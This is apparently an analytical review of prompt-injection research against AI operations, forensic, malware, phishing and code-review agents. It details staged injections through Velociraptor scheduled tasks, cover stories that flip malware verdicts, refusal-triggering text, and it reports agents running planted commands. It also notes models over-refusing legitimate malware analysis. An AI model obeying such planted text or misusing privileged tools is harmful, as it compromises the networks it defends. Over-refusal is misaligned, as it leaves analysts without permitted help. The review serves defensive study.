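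LogJack makes one part of the attack easier than AIOpsDoom did, because Shah put finished documents directly into the cloud account. AIOpsDoom had to send its text through a public website, which often produced an odd log line with a paragraph where a username should be. A visitor typing into a web form could not create some of Shah's documents, such as a complete incident report with a severity rating, a root cause and a remedy. Shah rightly notes that any user who can trigger an error may get text into a log, but this applies to some of the 32 texts much more than to others.

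### Noticing the attack and acting anyway

Shah concludes that noticing an attack and resisting it are separate abilities, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the attack in 115 runs and issued dangerous commands in 31. This is plausible, but the totals don't prove it, because every dangerous command could have come from runs in which Sonnet noticed nothing. The same is true of Opus 4.6, which noticed the attack in 128 runs and issued dangerous commands in 25.

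A case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence. The model identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address where the command would have sent stolen data. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting in a production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". Counting only exact copies of planted commands would miss this kind of harm, because an edited command can still carry out part of the attack.

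The results for the two Claude models would be easy to misread without the harmless texts. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack runs and 18% of harmless ones, so the attacks did not make it more likely to issue them. Some of the harmless texts were reports of resolved incidents that listed the completed steps, and Shah included them to see whether models would repeat those steps. An agent that changes a production system because it read about a past repair is a hazard even when nobody is attacking it.

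The attacks did affect which commands Opus ran. In 14 of the 25 attack runs where it ran a dangerous command, the command exactly matched the attacker's, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The other 11 were about 7% of all attack runs, well below the 18% rate of dangerous commands in the harmless runs. Opus usually noticed the attack, and perhaps that made it more careful, but Shah doesn't report enough detail to tell.

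Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, never copied a planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of attack runs and in none of the harmless ones. The attack texts evidently changed its behaviour without making it do what the attacker asked. Those commands may not all have been harmful. Shah's software classified commands by matching patterns, and one pattern covered any change to access permissions, so it might count a command that locks an attacker out as dangerous. Shah describes the classification as brittle and suggests using a language model as a judge instead.

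Llama 3.3 issued dangerous commands in 44% of harmless runs, so a company that gave it these tools would have a serious problem even without an attacker.

### Telling the agent not to fix anything

Shah repeated the experiment with an added instruction to report findings and not to execute any fixes or remediation commands. The rate of exact execution fell from 53.8% to 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 33.1% to 0.6% for Qwen3, from 8.8% to 0.6% for Opus 4.6, and to zero for every other model except Llama 3.3, which still ran the planted command in 30% of runs. With the harmless texts, no model issued a dangerous command.

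This is a large improvement for one added sentence. But the sentence is only text in the prompt, and the Llama result shows that a model may not follow it. Removing the command tools, which remained available, would protect the system whichever model the company used.

An agent can also obey the instruction and still recommend the planted repair to an engineer. LogJack doesn't count this as an attack, but Pasquini and colleagues would count it as a success for AIOpsDoom. Shah's results therefore show that the instruction stops most models from running the command themselves, but not that the resulting report is safe to follow, since an engineer who trusts the agent may run the command.

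### Five hidden alerts or one action

If each attempt to make the agent close an alert works with probability p and the attacker causes n alerts, the chance of hiding all of them is pⁿ. If each attempt to make the agent take an action works with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, the most effective planted text got malicious logs labelled benign 68% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who causes five alerts has a 14.5% chance (0.68⁵) of hiding them all. Opus 4.6 ran the exact planted command only 8.8% of the time, but at that rate an attacker who tries ten times has about a 60% chance (1 − 0.912¹⁰) of getting it to run at least once. To have the same chance of hiding all five alerts, the attacker would need each one to be mislabelled about 90% of the time.

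The two rates come from different experiments, and the 68% was measured on a small model from 2024 with a bare prompt. At the 17% that Canale measured for first attempts against Gemini 4, the chance of hiding five alerts drops to about one in 7,000. The chance of getting the agent to act also varies widely between models. At the 52.5% rate for GPT-4o, an attacker would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. Shah's upper estimate for the true rate against Sonnet 4.6 is 2.3%, which gives at most about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

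Both formulas also assume that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because the same model reads similar text each time. Dependence helps an attacker who wants to hide. If all five verdicts depended on a single weakness in the model, his chance of staying hidden would be 68% rather than 14.5%.

An attacker's chance of getting the agent to act depends on whether he varies the text. Shah gives repeat results for only three pairings of a model and a text, and in each the attack worked either five times out of five or not at all. Suppose that Opus's 14 exact copies came from three texts that nearly always work and that the other 29 never do. An attacker who picked one of the 32 texts and sent it ten times would succeed about 9% of the time. If he sent ten different texts, he would include at least one of the three that work about 69% of the time. The same clustering also makes Shah's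 margins of error too narrow, because they treat all 160 runs as independent.

The 60% also assumes that failure has no consequences for the attacker. Opus detected the attack in 80% of runs, so ten attempts should produce about eight warnings. Suppose somebody reads every warning and blocks the attacker at the first one, and that Opus detected none of the attacks that succeeded. The chance of a success before the first warning is then 8.8 divided by 88.8, or about 10%, which is lower than the 14.5% for hiding five alerts. Needing only one success helps the attacker if the company ignores its agent's warnings, or if the planted text is good enough to work the first time, as AIOpsDoom's usually was.

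### How much carries over to security agents

Pasquini and colleagues claim their attack will "readily transfer" to AI-run SOCs, but they leave testing this to future work. Shah's agents debug cloud systems and do not triage security alerts. So neither study gives a success rate for a security agent.

The same method of planting text should work well against security agents, and an attacker can trigger a security alert at least as easily as a fault alert. In one of the extended paper's extra tests, which is close to a SOC's work, Pasquini and colleagues used an alert that fires after 30 failed logins in a minute, and the planted text blamed the failures on the web server. The attack succeeded in all ten runs against Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted best in the main experiment. The attacker may not need an alert, since 11 of 15 attacks succeeded when the agent inspected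 the system on a schedule.

It is less clear whether the false explanation would also work on a SOC agent. An operations agent looks for faults, so a broken web server is a natural explanation for a burst of failed logins. A SOC agent looks for attackers and should find those logins suspicious. The attacker would need a story that fits that task, perhaps that an authorised security test caused the failures. Canale's experiment used cover stories of this kind, and they worked much less often on Gemini 4 than AIOpsDoom did on GPT-4o.

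The agent's tools also limit the damage. AIOpsDoom's repairs and LogJack's commands work only if the agent, or a person acting on its advice, can install software or change permissions. Google's and Microsoft's triage agents can do neither. But if a playbook acts on the agent's verdict, planted text might cause the playbook to isolate a healthy machine or lock out an innocent user. In LevelBlue's test, the summary named the wrong workstation. Such an error would lead a playbook to isolate that workstation only if the playbook took the machine's name from the agent's text rather than from the original alert.

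Attackers may find it easier to disrupt a SOC than to gain access to it. AIOpsDoom's most successful repair was the one that looked most like routine maintenance, and isolating a machine is routine in a SOC. Pasquini and colleagues cite two studies of older systems with similar results, in which attackers steered automated network-defence agents by tampering with telemetry. Those attackers had already broken into part of the system, while AIOpsDoom works from outside.

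Most SOCs also have a person review the agent's recommendation before it is carried out. The protection this gives depends on what the person checks. An analyst who reads only the agent's report will see a tidy diagnosis with correct version numbers, but not the paragraph of repair advice planted in a username field. Agents that can run forensic software from a command line are less protected if nobody approves each command, and their tools are more like those in Shah's experiment.

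## What can an attacker do through an agent that runs a forensic tool?

AIOpsDoom and LogJack targeted agents that repair systems. At Black Hat Asia in April 2026, Yusuke Nakajima, an incident responder at the Japanese IT company NTT DATA, described how he attacked an agent that investigates intrusions. The agent operated Velociraptor, a forensic tool that can do far more to a computer than the triage agents from Google and Microsoft can.

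### One server, thousands of machines

Velociraptor is an open-source program for investigating intrusions across a whole organisation. Each machine runs a small client that carries out commands from a central server. If an analyst asks which programs start automatically, the clients search their own disks and send back only the answers. Investigators traditionally copied data from a suspect machine and searched the copy later, but even a basic copy can take up several gigabytes, which makes this impractical for 100,000 machines.

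Analysts mostly use ready-made queries, which Velociraptor calls artifacts. One lists scheduled tasks and another lists running programs, but a few will run any command the analyst types, so the server that inspects a laptop can also change it. Velociraptor's documentation calls the system a "highly privileged service" and says that the server checks whether a user may launch an artifact, but the client does not. Once an artifact starts on a machine, it can do anything there. According to Velociraptor's *Artifact Security*, anyone with access to the command-running artifact could take over an entire network by sending one malicious command to every machine.

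Velociraptor has a "lockdown mode" designed to limit the damage from a stolen administrator account. It blocks the most dangerous actions, even for administrators, so a thief can't easily use the tool to spread from machine to machine. But lockdown also blocks new collections of evidence, so an organisation has to lift it during an incident, when an agent would be reading data the intruder left behind.

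### What changes when an agent holds the key

Outside programs can control Velociraptor by sending it queries, and the Velociraptor server runs any query the caller's permissions allow. An agent usually connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A small program called an MCP server, or bridge, gives the model a list of tools, such as one that lists the scheduled tasks on a named machine. When the model chooses a tool, the bridge turns that choice into a Velociraptor query and returns the result as text.

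A developer known as mgreen27 publishes one such bridge as a proof of concept. Glama's directory page, *Velociraptor MCP*, reproduces the instructions and lists dozens of tools for Windows, Linux and macOS. The analyst can ask in ordinary language what network connections a machine has and whether any program looks suspicious.

The installation instructions create a key with administrator rights. Velociraptor's documentation recommends against giving outside programs that role, although an example command on the same page does so. People seem to follow the example. A practitioner's walkthrough, *Velociraptor MCP* (2025), sets up the bridge with an administrator key and then tests it on a staged theft of files. Although nobody had planted any text to mislead it, the model said the evidence pointed to stolen data before there was any sign that the files had reached the USB drive.

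According to the bridge's current instructions, free-form queries, isolating a machine and killing a process are off unless the user enables them. The instructions list no such switch for two other tools, which launch an artifact by name on one machine or across the fleet. With an administrator key, those tools may still be able to launch artifacts that run commands. Glama's *Megaraptor MCP* describes a second bridge whose main features include arbitrary queries and fleet-wide hunts.

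A human analyst who finds a sentence addressed to an AI inside a scheduled task can treat it as a clue, but an agent receives that sentence in the same stream of text as the analyst's request and can use its key to act on it in the next step.

### Text in a scheduled task

In Nakajima's laboratory network, the intruder already controlled a Windows machine but not the Linux machines connected to it. An analyst asked the agent to investigate the Windows machine through Velociraptor. The demonstrations used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nakajima chose an open-weight model because forensic evidence is sensitive and many investigators won't send it to an outside company.

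The intruder creates a scheduled task, a Windows entry that starts a program at a set time, and names it to look like a system update. He puts his text in the task's arguments, the extra words Windows passes to the program when it starts. Investigators check scheduled tasks early because intruders often use them to restart their own software, so an agent doing its job properly collects the text. In *mcp velociraptor*, an early copy of mgreen27's code, the tool that lists scheduled tasks returns the arguments to the model by default.

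MCP delivers results in JSON, which uses brackets and quotation marks to show where each item begins and ends. The planted text opens with the characters that would close the current item and start a new one. The rest then looks like a separate message from a security administrator rather than part of the evidence.

Nakajima says that the extra brackets cause parsing errors, which make the agent misjudge where the data ends. Properly written software shouldn't make this mistake, because it marks such characters as content when it packages a result. The error more likely occurs in the model, which can only infer from the text's appearance where an item ends. Pandey and Bhujang's forged end-of-data markers worked in a similar way. Nakajima's text also claims authority, which was the other successful method in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. He didn't test either part alone, so his results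 don't show how much the imitated boundary contributes.

In a second version of the attack, which doesn't need a scheduled task, the agent is investigating suspicious network traffic and looks up the server at the other end. That server belongs to the attacker, and its reply includes planted text in a header, a line of technical information that browsers don't normally display. The text reaches the agent through its background research rather than through evidence from the Windows machine.

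### Hiding, misleading and taking over

Nakajima demonstrated three outcomes, which he calls Hide, Mislead and Exploit.

In the first case, the attacker uses the planted text to tell the agent to disregard the task data and report that the scan found no threat. This is worse than a wrong verdict on a single alert, because when an agent writes one report on a whole machine, one planted text can suppress every finding.

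In the second, the text instructs the agent to report a harmless program as suspicious and explain why. Nakajima's agent flagged a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task and invented reasons. An analyst might then spend hours on the wrong program, or remove it and close the case. The invented reasons make the error harder to catch, much as the accurate version numbers did in AIOpsDoom.

In the third outcome, the intruder gets the agent to use Velociraptor's power on his behalf. Nakajima found that the model was more likely to treat a direct request to run a program as a possible injection, so he split the attack into stages. In the scheduled task's text, he only asks the agent to open a note on the same machine, which sounds like ordinary forensic work. The note contains the next instruction. The agent therefore reads that instruction in the result of its own request, which Nakajima considers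 one of the main reasons the attack works.

He describes three uses of this method:

- The agent starts the intruder's program through Velociraptor, so the program runs with Velociraptor's elevated rights on a machine where the intruder's own rights may have been limited.
- The agent asks the server which machines are enrolled. If it finds Linux machines, it runs commands there that fetch and start the intruder's software. The intruder doesn't need to know the machines' names beforehand, because the agent looks them up.
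- The agent misuses a Velociraptor function that normally sends data to OpenAI for analysis, and confidential data goes to the attacker instead.

The slides include demonstrations of the first two but only a description of the third.

In these attacks, the intruder controls one Windows machine, leaves text on it, and waits for somebody to investigate, without ever logging in to the Velociraptor server or stealing its key. The agent then reads his text while operating one of the most powerful accounts on the network. An alert about the machine, which would usually harm an intruder, could start the attack by prompting the investigation. A thorough agent also helps him, because it reads more of the places where he could have left text. Velociraptor's audit log would attribute the recorded actions to the agent's account, which requested them.

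### The wording of the request

Nakajima measured only the hiding attack. He gave four models four versions of the analyst's request and ran each combination 50 times, for 800 trials. The requests get more casual from A to D. Request A sets out two steps and a fixed JSON format for the answer, while D asks for "a quick look" and a one-sentence impression. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

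| Request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B: concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| C: brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| D: casual | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

For three of the four models, changing only the analyst's wording shifted the attack's success rate by 84 to 100 percentage points. For Qwen3-235B, the rate rose from zero with request A to 100% with request B. The choice of model mattered about as much when the request was informal. With request D, the rate was 98% for Qwen3-235B and zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

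For request A, the attack succeeded in six of 50 trials with gpt-oss-120B, so Nakajima's slides understate that model's rate when they summarise the result as roughly 0% across all models. Even zero successes in 50 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

He credits the fixed format, which gives the model no natural place to write the attacker's sentence. This is plausible, but request A, unlike the others, also tells the model to look for signs of persistence, elevated privileges and odd file paths, and includes a sample answer that marks the machine as suspicious with 85% confidence. The model may have followed the checklist or copied the sample. The experiment had no clean machine, so nobody knows whether request A makes models flag every machine. The planted text was also written for free-form answers, and an attacker who guessed the format could write text to fit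 it. Fixed labels did not stop the wrong verdicts in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment.

Casual wording alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The attack worked less often with request D than with request C for three of the models, although the difference is tiny for Qwen3-235B. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it worked in 17 of 50 trials with C and in none with D. A company that had tested this model only with casual requests would have concluded that it was immune to this text. Analysts phrase the same question in different ways, so a test with one wording is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in use.

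### How far the results reach

The table doesn't measure how often an intruder could reach other machines. For that attack to work, the model must follow the first text, open the note, and carry out further steps without flagging them as suspicious. If four such steps each worked 80% of the time, independently, the whole chain would work about 41% of the time. The real figures could be much higher or lower. The demonstrations don't establish a success rate, but they show that the chain can work on one open-weight model, which is enough to justify caution with an administrator key.

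The measurements of the hiding attack are also limited. Nakajima published slides rather than a paper, and they don't define success precisely. The four models tested all date from 2025. Two are open-weight, and the other two are smaller, cheaper Google models. Organisations that keep evidence in-house may well run similar models, but the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models of late 2026. The test also had no trials without planted text, so in some of the "successes" the model might have missed the suspicious task anyway. However, the attack never succeeded against three of the models with request A, or against Gemini 2.5 Flash with request D, which suggests that those models could recognise the task.

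The takeover scenarios assume that the agent has administrator rights. Given the bridge's installation instructions, this is realistic for a quick trial, but a careful organisation would choose a more limited role. Nakajima says Velociraptor's investigator role would stop the takeover attacks but not the attacks that hide or mislead. However, Velociraptor's own documentation warns of "many escalation paths" from that role to control of the machines.

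The abstract of the 2026 Black Hat talk *The Dark Side of Autonomy* describes the problem as affecting any forensic tool connected to an autonomous agent, and mentions the AI summaries in Timesketch, a tool for building timelines of an intrusion. The mechanism should carry over to other tools, because every forensic tool collects text that intruders can write. The harm depends on the tool. A misled agent running a timeline tool could hide evidence or misdirect investigators, but it could run commands on other machines only if it had been given another tool for that.

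### Responses from toolmakers and researchers

No independent team appears to have repeated Nakajima's measurements. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (October 2026) treats planted text as a form of anti-forensics, the established term for techniques intruders use to frustrate an investigation. It offers a taxonomy and a proof of concept.

Velociraptor's developers don't seem to have responded publicly. *Velociraptor 0.77 Release* (Cohen, 2026), published about five weeks after the talk, lists the new features and security fixes but mentions neither agents nor prompt injection. This is partly understandable, because the bridges are separate projects and Velociraptor is working correctly when it returns exactly what the intruder wrote.

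StrangeBee, which makes the incident-response platform TheHive, tests models against hidden instructions before each release of its MCP server. It places the instructions in case descriptions and comments, and some tell the model to leak data or delete evidence. A model passes only if it ignores the instruction and also warns the analyst. In *TheHive MCP generally available*, the company recommends six models based on its accuracy and security tests. It also keeps the agent read-only by default, and says that these measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

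Canale's adaptive attacker often used cover stories to fool one of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The two results are compatible because a model can learn to refuse hidden instructions and still accept a false account of what a program is for.

Some vendors are letting agents write to case records as well as read them. Version 3.18 of the forensic tool Cyber Triage lets an AI client add notes and scores to a case, which the previous version only let it read. If planted text misleads the agent, its mistake can enter the case file, where the next investigator may read it as a finding.

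## Can malware, phishing messages and code mislead the AI that inspects them?

An attacker who plants text in a log has to fit it into a field meant for something else, such as a username or web address. He has far more room in a malicious program or phishing email because he writes all of it. Some security products now ask a language model whether such programs and emails are dangerous. A wrong answer can let a malicious program run, a phishing email reach its target, or harmful code enter a product that thousands of customers install.

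### Malware that addresses the AI

A model rarely reads a whole program, because even a small one is too long. Conventional software first extracts the informative parts, such as the readable text inside the file, its stated name and version, and the list of system functions it uses. The model reads this extract and returns a verdict with an explanation. The program's author chose most of the words in the extract and can add text that the program never uses.

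In early June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands uploaded such a program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. Its author had named it Skynet. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), it contained an order to forget all earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that there was no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the order and continued the analysis. The rest of the program looked half-finished too. It collected files such as the victim's private login key, but only printed them on the screen.

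The Stack, a technology news site, got a different result when it pasted the text on its own into chatbots. ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar replied that they had detected no malware, while Claude declined to comply. The two results are compatible because The Stack's reporters typed the instruction as users, and a chatbot normally does what its user asks. In Check Point's test, the instruction was one string in the code that the model was supposed to examine.

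### A malicious program with a false identity

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared direct orders with cover stories on the same files. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs from a public collection as malicious, and misjudged or was unsure about the other 15 before any attack. Choi and colleagues then added text to the 35 programs it had labelled malicious. Direct orders to call the file benign changed none of the verdicts to benign, but a false story that the program belonged to a real security product changed 30.

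The story had three parts: the name of a genuine product and its maker, explanations of the program's suspicious behaviour in the style of release notes, and a matching date, version number and file size. Choi and colleagues also tried three shorter stories with only the first two parts. Gemini labelled 14 of the 35 files benign when the text presented the program as an academic sample, 18 when it presented the program as a tool for an authorised security test, and 29 when it presented the program as an EDR product testing itself. EDR software and much malware both monitor other programs and start automatically with the computer, so this last story fit the behaviour Gemini could see. Adding the matching date, version number and file size made little difference, as the full story misled Gemini on 30 files in one run and 29 in another.

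The story worked less well on 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which resembled the malware that infects routers and cameras. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, never called a file benign:

| Model | Windows: benign | Windows: anything but malicious | Linux: benign | Linux: anything but malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
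| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Choi and colleagues treat the 25 and the 15 as partial successes for the attack, because a "suspicious" file may wait longer in an analyst's queue than a "malicious" one. But they counted these downgrades from Gemini's original verdicts, not from each model's own. A file that GPT-5.5 Pro labelled suspicious even without the story would therefore still appear in the table as a downgrade. Their separate data on the models' confidence include nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro labelled suspicious both with and without the story. The real number of downgrades is probably smaller, though the data don't show by how much.

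The zeros are more reliable, although a true rate of up to about 8% could still produce zero in 35. The attacker also used the same kind of story for every file and had only one attempt at each, whereas Canale's attacker could revise its text and try again.

Warning Gemini in the prompt that the text inside a file may be false reduced its benign verdicts from 29 to 15. It still labelled as benign 43% of the files that it had recognised as malware when the misleading text was absent.

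The changes also reduced detection by Windows Defender, a conventional scanner. It detected 39 of the original 50 Windows programs, but only 29 of those 39 after the changes, a loss of about a quarter. Gemini lost nearly nine-tenths of its detections. Defender doesn't interpret the story's text, and Choi and colleagues think the added material disturbed the file features it checks. They did not run the altered programs to confirm that they still worked, but they left the executable code alone.

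### One phrase, three tools

Some agents do more than give a quick verdict and help with reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its machine code. They use tools such as Ghidra, which turns machine code back into an approximation of the original source code. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built test programs with text planted in them and gave the extracted contents to two models.

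In one attack, text in the program being analysed recommended an unsafe next step to the analyst's AI assistant. The models proposed that step in 35 of 40 hostile cases and in none of 40 clean ones. When Santos-Grueiro presented everything from the program strictly as data, the models still proposed it in 15 cases, and a check outside the model then blocked all 15. In a later trial with output from real reverse-engineering tools, the attack produced no unsafe proposals. The success rate evidently depends heavily on how the text reaches the model, so the 35 of 40 result is a poor guide to any particular product.

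Another attack used misleading text instead of instructions to the AI. For example, a program might include the phrase "credential dump enabled" but no code that steals passwords. If one tool lists the phrase among the program's text, another shows it in the reconstructed code, and a third copies it into a summary, an assistant can cite all three in its report as separate evidence that the program steals passwords.

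Santos-Grueiro tested whether simple software rules would catch this. One rule accepted a claim if enough suitable records supported it. When the models' draft reports combined the output of three tools, this rule accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. He also tested half of the programs with only one tool's output, and the false claim never had enough support. A second rule traced the records to their origin and counted repeated views of the same item only once. It rejected all 32 false claims and kept all 32 true ones.

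The programs were artificial, and each was built to cause this mistake. But the same mistake is plausible in a real SOC, where the usual way to become more certain about a file is to run another tool on it. If every tool reads the same planted phrase, running more of them makes the false finding look better supported.

### Making the model refuse

A malware author can try to stop an AI's analysis altogether instead of seeking a benign verdict. AI developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous help, so he can add forbidden material to his program to trigger a refusal.

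In 2026, a campaign known as Hades spread malware through PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. SC Media reports that it affected 23 package versions. The file that steals data begins with a comment requesting help with biological and nuclear weapons, followed by the malicious code. Researchers at the security company Socket think the attackers probably wanted the comment to make an AI analyst refuse to analyze any of the file.

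The comment's position matters because some scanners send only the beginning of a file to a model. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) lists refusal, confusion and a premature verdict as possible results in poorly designed systems. Socket says that conventional detection still works, and calls the comment a trick against "naïve LLM-first triage systems".

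Conventional detection doesn't catch everything. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. Apple's built-in scanner recognised that exact file, but none of the conventional scanners on VirusTotal had flagged it a month after its upload. A SOC that relied on those scanners would have needed an AI analyst more than usual.

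The program contains text meant to mislead an AI model that inspects it. The file includes 38 fake system messages about an expired login, a full disk, a lack of memory and repeated failures. They imitate the markers that an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from a file's contents. If the deception works, the model treats its own session as broken and abandons the analysis or cuts it short. Other messages warn of injected instructions to try to make the model refuse to continue. SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the messages on a model, so they show what attackers are trying but not whether it works.

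SentinelLABS also mentions leaked code from Shai-Hulud, another malware campaign, which contained a special string meant to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing it. Anthropic had documented the string for testing. Nick Frichette explained on the website Hacking the Cloud that anyone who could get it into Claude's input could reliably stop Claude from responding. An attacker doesn't need to persuade or confuse the model. Frichette's entry now lists the technique as deprecated.

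Measurements of ordinary refusal are scarce and inconsistent. *Acoda* (2026), a paper on protecting code from AI analysis, added a harmless block of code with a loud warning that it was a dangerous attack. Two small models, DS-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B, each read ten samples three times. Each model refused in some of its 30 outputs, but in fewer than half. Both models are several generations old.

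In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 much harder to deter. He added false comments, legal threats and text about weapons to a harmless program. The model dismissed the additions as unused code or attempted injection in all seven tests, although he ran each only once. This is the closest available test of the Hades trick, and it suggests that a comment about weapons may have little effect on a good model.

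Functions that behaved like real malware had a greater effect. Opus 4.6 refused to help in all three runs when the functions were easy to read, but analysed such functions in full when Guzmán Lorenzo disguised them. Malware may therefore trigger a refusal even if the attacker adds no forbidden text. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found a related problem in 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused many legitimate requests that used hacking terms, and malware analysis was among the tasks they refused most.

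The damage from a refusal depends on how the software around the model handles it. If a scanner treats a missing verdict as "nothing found", the malicious file gets through. If the scanner sends every refusal to an analyst, the text about weapons draws attention to the file. An attacker could still waste the analysts' time by adding such text to hundreds of harmless files, but hiding one malicious file that way would be harder.

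### Phishing written for two readers

A phishing email has to deceive a person, but an AI filter may read it first. The sender can add text for the filter that doesn't appear on the recipient's screen. If this hidden text misleads the filter, the email reaches the inbox. If an employee then reports it, a triage agent such as Microsoft's reads the same email and may close the report.

A phishing campaign from August 2025 used emails that posed as Gmail notices. The visible text warned that the recipient's password was about to expire, according to Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection*. Red Hot Cyber reports that the hidden text was written like a chatbot prompt and referred to multilevel reasoning and producing ten different perspectives. It didn't ask the model to classify the email as benign. A model that followed the hidden text might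 work on the wrong task and miss the signs of phishing. If the model also opened tickets or passed cases to staff, it could do those tasks badly too.

A fake Booking.com invoice sent on 6 September 2025 contained hidden text instructing the AI model inspecting the email to classify it as benign, and describing it as a normal invoice from a business partner. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, which reports an analysis by the email-security company StrongestLayer, the text also included irrelevant comments in several languages. These were probably meant to confuse filters that check an email's language.

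Sublime Security's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* describes a third case, an email whose "Review Document" button led through several redirects and a fake security check to a page that stole passwords. The sender had pasted an unrelated customer-support conversation below a large blank space to make the email look like ordinary business. The sender combined these older tricks with text written for the AI filter. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports that Sublime sees this as a growing trend. Sublime sells email filters, so it is well placed to notice the trend but also has a reason to publicise it.

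These campaigns show what the senders hoped for, but a filter may have stopped every email. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) comes closer to measuring the danger, although it concerns phishing websites rather than emails. It tested models that judge a site from its address, code and appearance, and concludes that even leading models remained vulnerable to planted text, both in controlled tests and on real phishing sites.

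Hidden text takes almost no effort to add, so a sender may include it even if it rarely works. It can also make the email easier to catch. A company sending a genuine invoice has no reason to tell an AI that the invoice is harmless, so finding such a sentence is a good reason to block the email. A filter can also follow the links regardless of what the email says about them. The cover stories that worked on malware analysers are harder to catch by looking for suspicious text, because a phishing email can state its false business purpose openly, as phishing emails always have.

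### Code with the wrong names

Many software companies use AI to check code changes for mistakes or malicious additions before the changes become part of a product. Whoever submits a change controls both the code and everything that explains it, including the comments, the description and the names of variables and functions. A dishonest contributor can make the comments and most of the names misleading without breaking the program.

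Guzmán Lorenzo tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would notice false names in code. In a JavaScript program that simulates objects attracting and repelling each other, he replaced important names with misleading ones, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes objects apart. When the code was easy to read, the model noticed the wrong names in every test.

He then scrambled the program's structure, encoded its names and asked the model to restore it to readable form. The wrong names survived in all eight ordinary runs, and in all five runs with a second program that finds the shortest path between two points. In 15 of the 17 runs he examined for this, the model used the wrong names even though it correctly described the operation in a comment or in the surrounding text. The names also survived in all 12 runs of a test with four versions of the request, including one that said outright that the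 names might be hostile. When he asked for a fresh program instead of a restored one, they survived in one of five runs with the first program and in none of five with the second.

Whether the model made a mistake is debatable, because the names were in the scrambled code and a faithful restoration should arguably keep them, as Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges. The danger comes later, if a person or another agent reads only the restored code and trusts its names. An attacker would have trouble using this to hide malware, because the model corrected names drawn from malware vocabulary. Guzmán Lorenzo designed, ran and scored these tests alone, using two short programs and almost entirely one model.

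Restoring a program is a different task from deciding whether to accept a change, so these results don't measure how often AI reviewers approve dangerous code. Earlier work that Guzmán Lorenzo cites is closer to that question. CoTDeceptor disguised code in several stages and evaded vulnerability detectors that reason step by step. Li and colleagues found that disguising code often made models worse at detecting vulnerabilities, but sometimes made them better. Wang and colleagues found that misleading names harmed older code models more than random names did, presumably because random names contain no false information.

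A security reviewer can also err by refusing to help with harmless code. When Guzmán Lorenzo gave Opus 4.6 the harmless program with wrong names and framed the task as security work, he recorded a refusal in all five runs. However, he detected refusals by searching for certain words, including "malware", which a helpful answer to a security question could easily contain. Some of the five responses may therefore not have been refusals.

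### Hostile web pages

Nakajima planted text in a server's reply, but a website's owner can also plant it in any page that an investigating agent opens. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) studied how common this is on the public web.

Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. It first looked for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify whether each phrase belonged to the page or seemed out of place, and people checked the results. The phrase search alone would have been misleading, because most of the matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

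Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of detections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32%. Google doesn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If the later snapshot contained more pages, that could explain part of the rise. Two points in time are also weak evidence of a trend.

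The instructions Google found on the pages were less alarming than the percentage. Many were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or requests that AI agents stay away. Google also saw a few attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete a user's files. Most seemed to be experiments or jokes by individual website owners, and Google found few signs of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

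Google's method is poorly suited to finding the text that misleads AI most effectively. A search for orders to ignore instructions will find crude attempts, which failed on all 35 files in Choi and colleagues' experiment, but will mostly miss a page that calmly explains why a suspicious server belongs to a security company. The archive also leaves out most social media and any page behind a login.

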